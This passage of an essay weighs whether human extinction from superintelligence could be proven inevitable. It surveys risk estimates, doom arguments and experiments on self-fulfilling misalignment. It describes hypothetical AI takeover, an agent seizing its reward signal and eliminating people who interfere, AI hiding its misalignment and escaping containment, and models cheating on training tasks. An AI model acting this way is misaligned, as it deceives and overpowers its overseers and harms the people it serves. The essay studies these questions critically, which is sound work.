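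Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer rules that governments adjust as they observe what AI does. That is sensible for harms people can survive and learn from. MIRI argues against such proposals that people would probably not survive waiting to see, because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is. The driver heading for the wall had the same difficulty, since nothing marked the last moment she could stop. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether there will be clear warning while people can still act on it.

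Oldenburg and Papyshev also examine only one text per camp, which is a small sample, and they describe their study as a snapshot. Critch and Tsimerman's paper shows that some other people who worry about extinction explicitly deny that it is inevitable.

### The warnings of late 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

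Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that month. He once led the company's work on alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. In the warning that Axios quotes, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" as a result. He gave no number there. His condition resembles the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he says only that deaths could follow.

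Other well-known estimates also fall far short of certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes other than extinction.

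In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone, and objects to sweeping predictions made with "unwarranted certainty". This could be a fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that extinction is nearly certain once somebody builds superintelligence. It does not fit Hubinger, whose figure is compatible with survival being much more likely than extinction.

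The strongest language of inevitability that Klainerman quotes comes from Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman was describing rapid progress in AI, and his company could still have switched off its computers. The sceptic, by contrast, used the event horizon as an image of a universe in which people can only watch.

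An overall figure such as Hubinger's combines a forecast about people with a forecast about AI. Someone might arrive at 10 percent by thinking that people are 50 percent likely to build superintelligence within the decade, and that doom is 20 percent likely if they do. Someone else might reach the same total with 12.5 and 80 percent. The second person largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what superintelligence would do, but is much more confident that nobody will build it in that time.

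## What a proof of inevitability would have to assume

People who put the risk of doom at 10 percent think humanity will probably avoid it. A proof that doom is inevitable would need the every-policy claim, that doom follows whichever available policy people adopt.

### Six premises

A proof that runs from today to doom would need premises like these:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Somebody will build it.
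3. It will be misaligned, and its unintended goals will lead it to kill everyone if it can.
4. It will be able to kill everyone.
5. People will not be able to reverse the failure, because they will get no chance to correct the system before it is too late.
6. No available policy would make any of the first five premises false.

If the first five premises are true, the course people will actually take leads to doom. Another course might still avoid it, so the proof also needs the sixth premise to show that doom is inevitable. On the small map, for example, "always continue" led to Doom, but people could have stopped.

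It is also the hardest to establish, because a single policy that works would refute it, however expensive or unpopular. For example, the proof would have to show that the world's governments could not dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, not just that they won't, or that somebody would build superintelligence even if they all did.

The sixth premise gets easier to defend as people have fewer options. If a hostile superintelligence were already running on computers all over the world, it would be too late to ban building one, and the proof would only have to cover what people could do against the existing superintelligence.

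### The book's case in four parts

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to test a method for checking whether decision makers understand a safety argument. They take its central claim to be that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and split this into four parts:

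| Part | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Reachable | Capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier stops current techniques short of superintelligence |
| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect the goals that training produces, AI will tend to seek power, and even an AI that was merely indifferent to people could kill them |
| Overpowers | The AI would gain a decisive advantage over humanity and escape containment |
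| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the AI would hide its misalignment until people had lost control |

The central claim is conditional, so none of the four parts is a prediction that anyone will build superintelligence. The claim doesn't strictly need "Reachable". If current techniques could never produce superintelligence, the claim would still be true, but only because its condition could never be met. "Reachable" matters because without it there would be nothing to worry about.

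To recommend a treaty, the book must also claim that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these two claims far less fully. A proof of inevitability would have to deny the first claim, since a treaty that averted catastrophe would be the kind of policy that premise 6 rules out.

They also sort systems by how well people can test claims about them, and put superintelligence in the least testable class. It has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge claims about it only by the quality of the reasoning behind them. For example, the claim that capability grows with computing power and data fits the record so far, but nobody knows whether it will hold up to superintelligence.

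### Bensinger's answer to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the argument for doom, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people who expect ruin do so because of many separate lines of evidence, not a crisp deduction.

His argument concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. I call it "science-level AI" here for short, though Bensinger's own term is "STEM-level AGI". It has five steps:

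1. As a strong default, science-level AIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. As a strong default, they won't value human survival.
3. As a strong default, developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come before the invention of science-level AI, then, given steps 1 to 3, early versions will very likely kill everyone.
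5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The first two steps assume no breakthrough in alignment, and the third assumes no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. "Early" means within five years of the invention.

| Premise for inevitability | Barrett and colleagues | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| People can build it | Reachable | Assumed for science-level AI, step 3 for stronger systems |
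| Somebody will build it | Absent | Assumed for science-level AI, step 3 for stronger systems |
| It will be misaligned | Unaligned | Steps 1 and 2 |
| It will be able to kill everyone | Overpowers | Step 3 |
| The failure is irreversible | Irreversible | No separate step |
| No available policy would help | Absent | Step 5, but only as a forecast |

Step 5 is a prediction that breakthroughs won't come, which is a weaker claim than that people could not achieve them. Bensinger writes that MIRI is much more interested in changing this premise than in describing it. He also reports Yudkowsky's view that a safe AI is possible in principle, but too difficult for people to build under time pressure with anything like their present understanding.

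Step 1 assumes that power is useful for almost any goal. Several researchers have tried to prove this formally, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

Bensinger anticipates the objection that three strong defaults may not be enough to make the conclusion "very likely". He says he could switch to explicit probabilities, or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make step 4 true. But that stipulation makes the first three steps stronger claims, which are harder to defend.

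### What four likely premises guarantee

Suppose a valid argument has four premises, each 90 percent likely to be true. Its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the four separate probabilities of error, which is 40 percent. The argument therefore guarantees its conclusion a probability of only 60 percent. For n premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the rule is:

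P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The guarantee shrinks quickly as premises are added:

| Premises, each at 90% | Guaranteed probability of the conclusion | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 40% | 53.1% |
| 9 | 10% | 38.7% |

If the premises are either all true or all false, and each is 90 percent likely, the probability that all of them are true is also 90 percent, however many there are. To guarantee a 99 percent chance that six equally likely premises are all true, someone would need to be about 99.8 percent sure of each.

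These figures are minimums, so a low one is no evidence that people are safe, because AI might destroy humanity in a way the argument doesn't cover. The result also depends on how finely the reader divides the argument. The four parts of the book's case contain nine smaller claims, and a reader who gave each claim 90 percent out of habit would get a much lower figure than if she had given 90 percent to each of the four parts. If a part is 90 percent likely and needs two claims to be true, each claim must be at least 90 percent likely, and usually more.

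In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. By existential catastrophe he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which some people might survive. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10 percent. If every premise were equally likely given the ones before it, raising each probability from about 61 to about 68 percent would double the total from 5 to 10 percent.

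### An agent that takes over its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If its developers send it a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like, the agent can explain the reward in two ways. Its goal may be to bring about such states or to receive the reward signal. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has a reason to try controlling the signal directly.

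University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, then eliminate anyone who might remove it. More energy would always make the camera a little safer, so the agent would keep taking it until people had none left to grow food.

The argument depends on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

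1. It will think up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong bias against the idea that its goal is the signal itself.
4. Testing which explanation is right will cost it little.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
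6. It is likely to beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Four of these say only what is likely or probable, so the conclusion would not be certain even if all six were true.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, discusses doubts about each assumption. The third probably fails for an agent that has only seen chess boards, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer's memory. The fourth may fail for an agent that cares only about the near future, because an experiment would take up much of the time it cares about.

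Critics of the first assumption say that a trained agent may not try to get reward. Cohen answers that an agent placed in a series of unfamiliar video games could do well only by working out what earns reward. One reader gave the example of a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he wants. Like the monk, an agent can understand how to get more reward without pursuing it. Cohen's argument applies only to agents that treat reward as evidence of their goal, and whether training will produce such agents is a separate question.

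To estimate the risk, Cohen lists the ways people might survive and gives each a deliberately generous probability:

| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against dangerous AI | 20% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone using ordinary means or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone using very advanced AI that avoids an assumption | 13% |
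| Almost nobody is careless, even without laws | 3% |
| At least one assumption fails for every agent that careless people run | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

He adds the figures as though no two of these could happen together, which makes the total as high as possible. Survival therefore has a probability of at most 61 percent, and catastrophe at least 39 percent. The essay was an entry for a prize on the risk if AGI arrived by 2070, so it assumes that AGI arrives.

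The last row depends most on the paper. Cohen thinks some of the assumptions could fail for many agents. For example, he gives a 40 percent chance that the second fails for at least 40 percent of them. But people are safe by this route only if some assumption fails for every such agent, because a single exception could kill everyone. His 10 percent is a judgement, not a calculation. Raising it to 30 percent would lower the minimum risk to 19 percent, and at 50 percent the argument would no longer establish any minimum.

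Cohen also rejects premise 6. He thinks there are probably practical laws that would prevent dangerous AI if people obeyed them, and he has drafted one. He is pessimistic because he doubts that governments will pass and enforce such laws.

### Landry and Ellen's argument from selection

Cohen's argument starts from what an AI wants. Forrest Landry, who has a background in analytical philosophy, argues that AGI would eventually cause human extinction whatever goals its builders gave it. Remmelt Ellen has worked with him to explain the argument to AI safety researchers. By AGI they mean machinery that learns, and that maintains and replaces its own parts without human help. The argument has five steps:

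1. The parts wear out, so the machinery must keep making new ones, and its hardware and code change over time.
2. To keep people safe, it would have to detect, predict and correct the effects of all these parts on the world. It can do this only incompletely, because the world is far more complex than any model the machinery can hold.
3. Parts whose effects help to create more parts like them become more common, as in natural selection, even if nobody intended this.
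4. These parts need conditions that people cannot survive. Making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, for example, and chips run best when very cold.
5. The machinery therefore gradually changes the planet to suit its parts, and people die out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen distinguishes two conclusions: that nobody can guarantee that AGI will stay safe, and that AGI will certainly cause extinction in the long run. Step 2 supports only the first. A thermostat can't track every draught in a house, but it can still keep the rooms warm enough to live in. To support the second, Landry and Ellen need to show that selection will eventually overwhelm any correction the machinery can make. Yampolskiy's argument about perpetual safety has a similar gap.

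One critic pointed out that failures in chip factories don't build up until they kill everyone there, because people and machines detect and fix errors. Ellen replied that a factory depends on workers and the wider human economy, so it can't harm people too much without harming itself. AGI that didn't need people would not have this constraint. This is a good reply about factories, but it doesn't show that other constraints would fail. Another reader argued that an AI with good goals would notice the danger and prevent it, by shutting itself down if necessary. Ellen answered that this assumes a degree of control that AGI couldn't have. But an AI wouldn't need complete control to detect that the air was becoming unbreathable.

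The critic also complained that outsiders cannot check Landry's reasoning. It rests on a 517-page book of metaphysics that uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses, and the critic thought Landry should be the one to present his case in a clear, standard form. Ellen replied that he had never claimed there was a mathematical proof. He said that Landry reasons formally but in his own notation, and that they had stopped using the word "proof" because readers misunderstood it. He also said that a result experts had missed for twenty years was bound to look unfamiliar. That may be true, but nobody can rely on an argument as a proof until other people can follow its steps.

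According to Ellen, Landry has been working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of the first conclusion. The model is meant to establish what share of all the output sequences AGI might produce would be lethal, how closely these are mixed with harmless ones, and whether a simpler control system could tell them apart. The critic expected the theorem to be sound, but its premises to be too strong for it to reveal much about real AI. Even if the model works as Ellen hopes, it will show only that nobody can guarantee safety, and extinction will still need a separate proof. The argument also applies only if people build AGI, which Ellen thinks they should never do.

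### Do safe policies have measure zero?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five mathematical barriers to making AI safe. The first concerns how rare safe policies are. A policy is the rule by which a neural network turns inputs into outputs, and the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, determine that rule. Yao argues that the parameter settings that give a reliably safe policy have "measure zero" among all possible settings. A line on a page has measure zero because it has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it exactly.

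The proof outline rests on the premise that some tiny change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. The safe settings would then never fill a solid region, and the conclusion is that they therefore have measure zero. That last step is invalid, because the irrational numbers never fill a stretch of the number line (every stretch contains fractions), but their total length is that of the entire line. The premise is also doubtful, because a network well within the safety limit should stay within it if the change is small enough.

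Yao's experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard below the chosen limit of 1 percent. Such policies are rare, but if they had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

Even if safe settings did have measure zero, training could still find them, because it doesn't choose settings at random. The lowest point of a bowl has no area, but a marble released on the side rolls towards it. Training also follows a slope, adjusting the parameters step by step to improve a score. Yao has a separate theorem that a typical training path will almost never meet the safe settings. The theorem requires these settings to have at least two dimensions fewer than the space around them, which measure zero does not guarantee. For example, a line across a page has measure zero but only one dimension fewer than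 the page, and a pen moving from top to bottom has to cross it.

The argument from rarity would also imply that developers can't train a network to translate French. Hardly any random settings produce such a network, yet developers train them all the time because they can measure how good a translation is. Yao argues more convincingly that safety is harder to measure, since developers would need more than a million independent real-world examples to learn about a disaster that happens once in a million cases. This makes safe AI harder to train, but it doesn't make doom inevitable.

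### Is safety too hard to check?

Yao's second barrier is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is "coNP-complete". A single harmful input proves that a policy is unsafe, but there may be no quick way to confirm that a safe policy is safe. A policy with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Yao proves the result by turning any formula of basic logic into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for checking every policy would therefore also give a fast method for checking every formula, which most computer scientists believe does not exist.

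But a result about all programs does not rule out proofs about a particular one. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. If the hardware and the few other things the proof relies on work correctly, common memory errors can never crash seL4. The researchers fixed the bugs they found during the work, and the proof covers the repaired code. AI developers could likewise choose designs that are easier to verify.

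The comparison with seL4 is limited because a large AI model is much harder to analyse and "does no harm" lacks the exact definition that "no memory errors" has. Yao also argues that the worst case matters because a powerful AI will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This justifies worrying about unusual inputs, but a proof about one program can cover every input within the proof's limits. The theorem is about unusual programs, and developers can refuse to use a program they cannot check.

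An AI may be safe even if nobody can verify that it is, just as a saving move in chess may work even if nobody can prove it. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion, would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days. This assumes that every error is catastrophic, but most might be as minor as a misspelt name.

Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that almost any sufficiently complex network chosen at random will have "catastrophes" nearly everywhere. This is the theorem's misleading name for points where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A smoke alarm has such a point at the level of smoke that sets it off, and would be useless without it. The paper concludes that perfect control is impossible and that people should work out how to operate safely without it, which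 would be pointless advice if doom were inevitable.

*The Alignment Trap* also leaves people with choices. They can limit AI's capabilities, accept a risk they cannot verify, or look for a new approach to safety. Yao says the first choice would allow formal guarantees, so these theorems do not support premise 6 either.

### What a computer can check

Yao writes that work is under way to check the core theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Such a check could expose an invalid step, such as the inference to measure zero, but it would not show whether the assumptions fit real AI systems.

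A Lean version of Gödel's proof that God necessarily exists illustrates the difference. The proof defines a God-like being as one that has every "positive" property, and its axioms specify how positive properties behave. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) translated a large collection of results about this proof into Lean, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. Lean checks every step, so readers do not have to trust Claude. Lean can also list the axioms that each proof uses.

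The axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript contradict one another. Researchers discovered this with automated provers in 2016, and Benzmüller later confirmed it in Lean. Anything follows from a contradiction, so these axioms would prove both that God exists and that God does not exist.

A later version by the logician Dana Scott avoids the contradiction, and its axioms do imply that a God-like being exists. They also imply "modal collapse", the result that whatever is true is necessarily true. Anyone who accepted Scott's axioms could therefore infer "doom is necessary" from "doom will happen", which is normally a fallacy. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the axioms. Reversing the assumptions in a corresponding way yields a proof that an evil being necessarily exists. Lean accepts both proofs because each conclusion follows from its premises.

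Someone could prove doom in Lean in a few lines by entering the six premises as axioms and deriving the conclusion from them. Lean would verify the derivation and list the six axioms, but this would not show whether the axioms are true.

The author would also have to define terms such as "superintelligence" and "available policy", and a small mistake can change what a proof establishes. Benzmüller's collection includes a deliberately faulty version of a theorem by Georg Cantor. The faulty version is false, though it differs from the correct one only in the types of object it refers to. Similarly, if someone's definition of "available policy" accidentally left out international treaties, Lean could verify a proof that doom was inevitable even though a treaty would prevent it.

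## What happens when people read the proof

A computer that checks a proof of doom doesn't change anything the proof describes, but people who read the proof may act differently as a result.

### Is every proof too late?

One reader told the essayist that any real proof of doom would come too late. The reader reasoned that something formally proven is true, unless the proof is wrong, and that nobody wants doom to be true.

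This is correct for an unconditional proof, which concludes that doom will come. If its premises are true and its steps are valid, nothing its readers do will prevent doom. If they do prevent it, one of the premises was false. Suppose a premise is that somebody will build superintelligence, and the proof frightens every government into enforcing a ban. The premise is then false and the proof unsound, although the premise might have been true if nobody had read the proof.

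The objection fails for a conditional proof, because readers can make the condition false. If an engineer proves that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, the council can put up a weight limit. The bridge then stays up and the proof is still correct. The weight limit would be too late only if the lorry was already on the bridge.

### A machine that defies predictions

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. You type in a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. She calls this a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build, and it can be completely deterministic.

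The box seems to conflict with an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Suppose this intelligence is part of a deterministic universe and has to type its prediction into the box. The prediction should be right, because the past and the laws of nature determine what the box will do, but the box is wired to make it wrong.

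Ismael concludes that determinism does not guarantee that a universe contains such a predictor. Part of her argument is that nobody inside the universe can gather enough information in time. Events anywhere within about a billion kilometres, the distance light travels in an hour, may affect what happens in a room an hour from now. Nothing travels faster than light, so information about the most distant of these events can't reach the room until the hour is up. Ismael also argues that, from the room's point of view, those distant events are not yet fixed. People who think of time as a single block would disagree, but they can still accept her point about information.

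The prediction is also one of the causes of what the box does. To get the answer right, the predictor must first predict what it will type. Once it has worked that out, it has to change its answer, and then change it again. More computing power would not help. A predictor that keeps its answer to itself doesn't have this problem, and neither does an observer outside the universe who knows the universe's total state.

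So a future can be fixed even though nobody can correctly announce it to the people involved. The past may have settled both what somebody types into the box and which light flashes, but any prediction typed into a working box will be wrong. People can also correctly announce a result when the events leading to it aren't fixed. For example, a careful player can truthfully say that she won't lose at noughts and crosses, even if her opponent's moves are a matter of chance.

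The box can't defy every prediction. If you tell it that it will fall when you drop it, it falls. Similarly, people can defy a prediction that they will keep building AI, but not a prediction that the sun will rise. A proof of doom is therefore vulnerable to defiant readers if it relies on a forecast of what they will choose. (An agent that follows the chicken rule, and so does whatever it proves it won't do, defies its own predictions in the same way.)

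### Forecasts that allow for their readers

Most people respond to predictions, even if they don't set out to defy them. Ismael mentions that published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could still publish an accurate forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about social events in general, such as changes in prices. All three found that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps.

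Their reasoning also applies to doom. Let p be the probability of doom that forecasters announce, and let r(p) be the true probability once people have heard the announcement and responded. The announcement is accurate if:

p = r(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of r. There must be one if r has no jumps. When the announced probability p is 0, the true probability r(p) can't be lower, so r(p) is at least p. When p is 1, r(p) can't be higher, so it is at most p. Without jumps, r(p) must therefore equal p for some value of p from 0 to 1.

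Suppose that r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, so that people try harder to prevent doom the likelier they think it is.

| Announced probability of doom | True probability after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so 40 percent is the only accurate announcement. Forecasters could also find it by trial and error, if people responded afresh each time. If they announced 60 percent, the true figure would be 30. If they then announced 30, it would be 45, and if they announced 45, it would be 37.5, getting closer to 40 each time.

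Announcing a 40 percent risk is accurate, because the risk is then 40 percent, but announcing certain doom would lower it to 10 percent. This may tempt forecasters to exaggerate, but the table's figures apply only if people believe the announcement. If people found out that forecasters exaggerate, the next announcement of 100 percent might have much less effect. Forecasters could instead tell the truth by publishing the whole table, which shows that behaving as if doom were certain would cut the risk to 10 percent.

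If r has a jump, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose governments halt AI development if the announced risk is at least 50 percent, and otherwise carry on. Halting leaves a risk of 10 percent, and carrying on leaves a risk of 80 percent. Any announcement below 50 percent is then too low, and any announcement of 50 percent or more is too high. Ismael's box is an extreme case of this. But if many governments each have a different threshold, their combined response may be nearly continuous.

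Chance can also remove the jump. Suppose we add a source of randomness to the box, so that if you announce that it will flash green with probability p, it does so with probability 1 − p. Announcing "50 percent" is then accurate, although no definite prediction of the colour was accurate for the original box. Low-level chance can therefore make a correct public forecast possible, but only of a probability.

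### Announcing certain doom

Forecasters can truthfully announce that doom is certain only if r(1) = 1. In the example r(1) is 0.1, so anyone who convinced people that doom was certain would probably be wrong. For the same reason, Jedlička's complaint that doom scenarios leave out people's reactions to AI matters a lot for a proof.

But r(1) = 1 doesn't show that doom is inevitable. Suppose that people lose heart as the announced risk rises, so that r(p) = 0.1 + 0.9p². Announcing certain doom would then be accurate, because everyone who heard it would give up. Announcing a risk of about 11 percent would also be accurate, and people would have a good chance of survival. If forecasters chose to announce certain doom, their announcement would cause it.

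A proof that doom is inevitable must therefore cover every way people could respond to it. They might ignore it, panic, give up, or halt AI development worldwide, and doom would have to follow in each case. If the proof assumes one particular response, it is only a forecast of how its readers will behave, and they may read the forecast and act differently.

### Do warnings of extinction make people care less?

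Whether r rises or falls depends on how people respond. The best evidence on warnings about AI comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

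The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Reading them did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this didn't happen in the third.

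This is good evidence that people don't simply shut out such warnings. But the headlines described catastrophe as a risk, not as inevitable, and the article reports only what people thought, not what they did afterwards or how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings of extinction might still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

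*Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because people often give the answers they think a researcher wants.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 people in the United States, who picked the most and least compelling of four messages in each question. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. The paper predicts that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because reminders of death make them defensive.

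The test doesn't support that prediction directly. It ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 had made people keener to act. It also didn't measure defensiveness, and some people may have rejected the extinction messages because they didn't believe them. Still, the result gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs if they want people to sign a petition.

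### Do claims of inevitability make people give up?

Claims that something is inevitable may affect people differently from warnings that it could happen, and researchers have tested such claims much less. *Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment about climate change. One group reads that evolution has left people badly equipped to deal with distant threats, which makes inaction seem natural and unavoidable. A second group reads about successful campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. The researchers then measure how fatalistic people are about the climate. The experiment could show whether saying "people will never act" helps to make it true, but the conference abstract gives no results.

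*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) draws on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils often felt hopeless about the future and unable to influence it. The paper calls this "AI resignation" and links it partly to stories that present AI as inevitable. But the pupils also described trying to limit their screen time and failing, and one said of his habit of watching videos, "Like, what else am I supposed to do?" Workshops can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the apps. The stories were also about the spread of AI, not doom.

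Politicians may respond in a similar way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. A witness from Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper argues that a belief in inevitability led him to treat a pause as unfeasible. That is plausible, but he may have been making a reasonable forecast. The forecast could still help make itself true, since a senator who expects no pause has little reason to propose one.

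### Experiments on belief in free will

A proof of doom based on determinism might also persuade readers that they have no free will. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that weakening people's belief in free will made them behave worse. They gave 30 students a passage to read, and half of the students got one saying that scientists now regard free will as an illusion. The students then did 20 sums on a computer that showed each answer unless they pressed a key. The researchers had asked them to press it and work out the sum themselves. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear about 14 times on average, compared with about 10 times for the others.

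Other researchers tried to repeat this finding with more people and failed. In 2023 Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined the results of 145 experiments in which people read or watched something meant to change their belief in free will. The material slightly weakened that belief, but there was little evidence that it changed how people behaved.

Even if the original finding had held up, we could infer little from it about how people react to a proof of doom. Cheating at sums is not the same as giving up on preventing a disaster, and a person can reject free will without being a fatalist.

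### When an AI reads the prediction

AI systems also learn from what people publish. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If the AIs in that text mostly turn against people, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It would raise r(p), because a widely discussed proof of doom would make doom more likely.

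In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text, one on text with most material about AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents. The invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one of those two versions and well for the other.

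The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share their developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Some of the situations resembled those in the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents didn't draw on.

| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook situations |
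|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in situations like the ones they described. They also totalled more than 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 40,000 long books. One published proof and all the discussion it provoked would add far less text.

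Removing text about AI made a bigger difference. This suggests that what people already write about AI makes models somewhat worse, but we can't tell how much of that is due to predictions of doom, because the filter took out general discussion of AI as well as science fiction about sinister machines.

Developers normally train a model further after pretraining, to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the version trained on text about bad behaviour became less misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on examples of it. But when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, they found lasting increases in misalignment. The version trained on text about good behaviour remained much less misaligned than the ordinary one. It made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, against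 34 percent for the ordinary version, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Larger models have given weaker results. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the same invented documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour was at least as well aligned as one trained on no extra documents. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may help simply by drawing a model's attention to alignment.

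*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then became misaligned in other ways. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the connection between this kind of cheating and being bad. So a text may affect a model more by teaching it what kind of AI behaves badly than by predicting bad behaviour.

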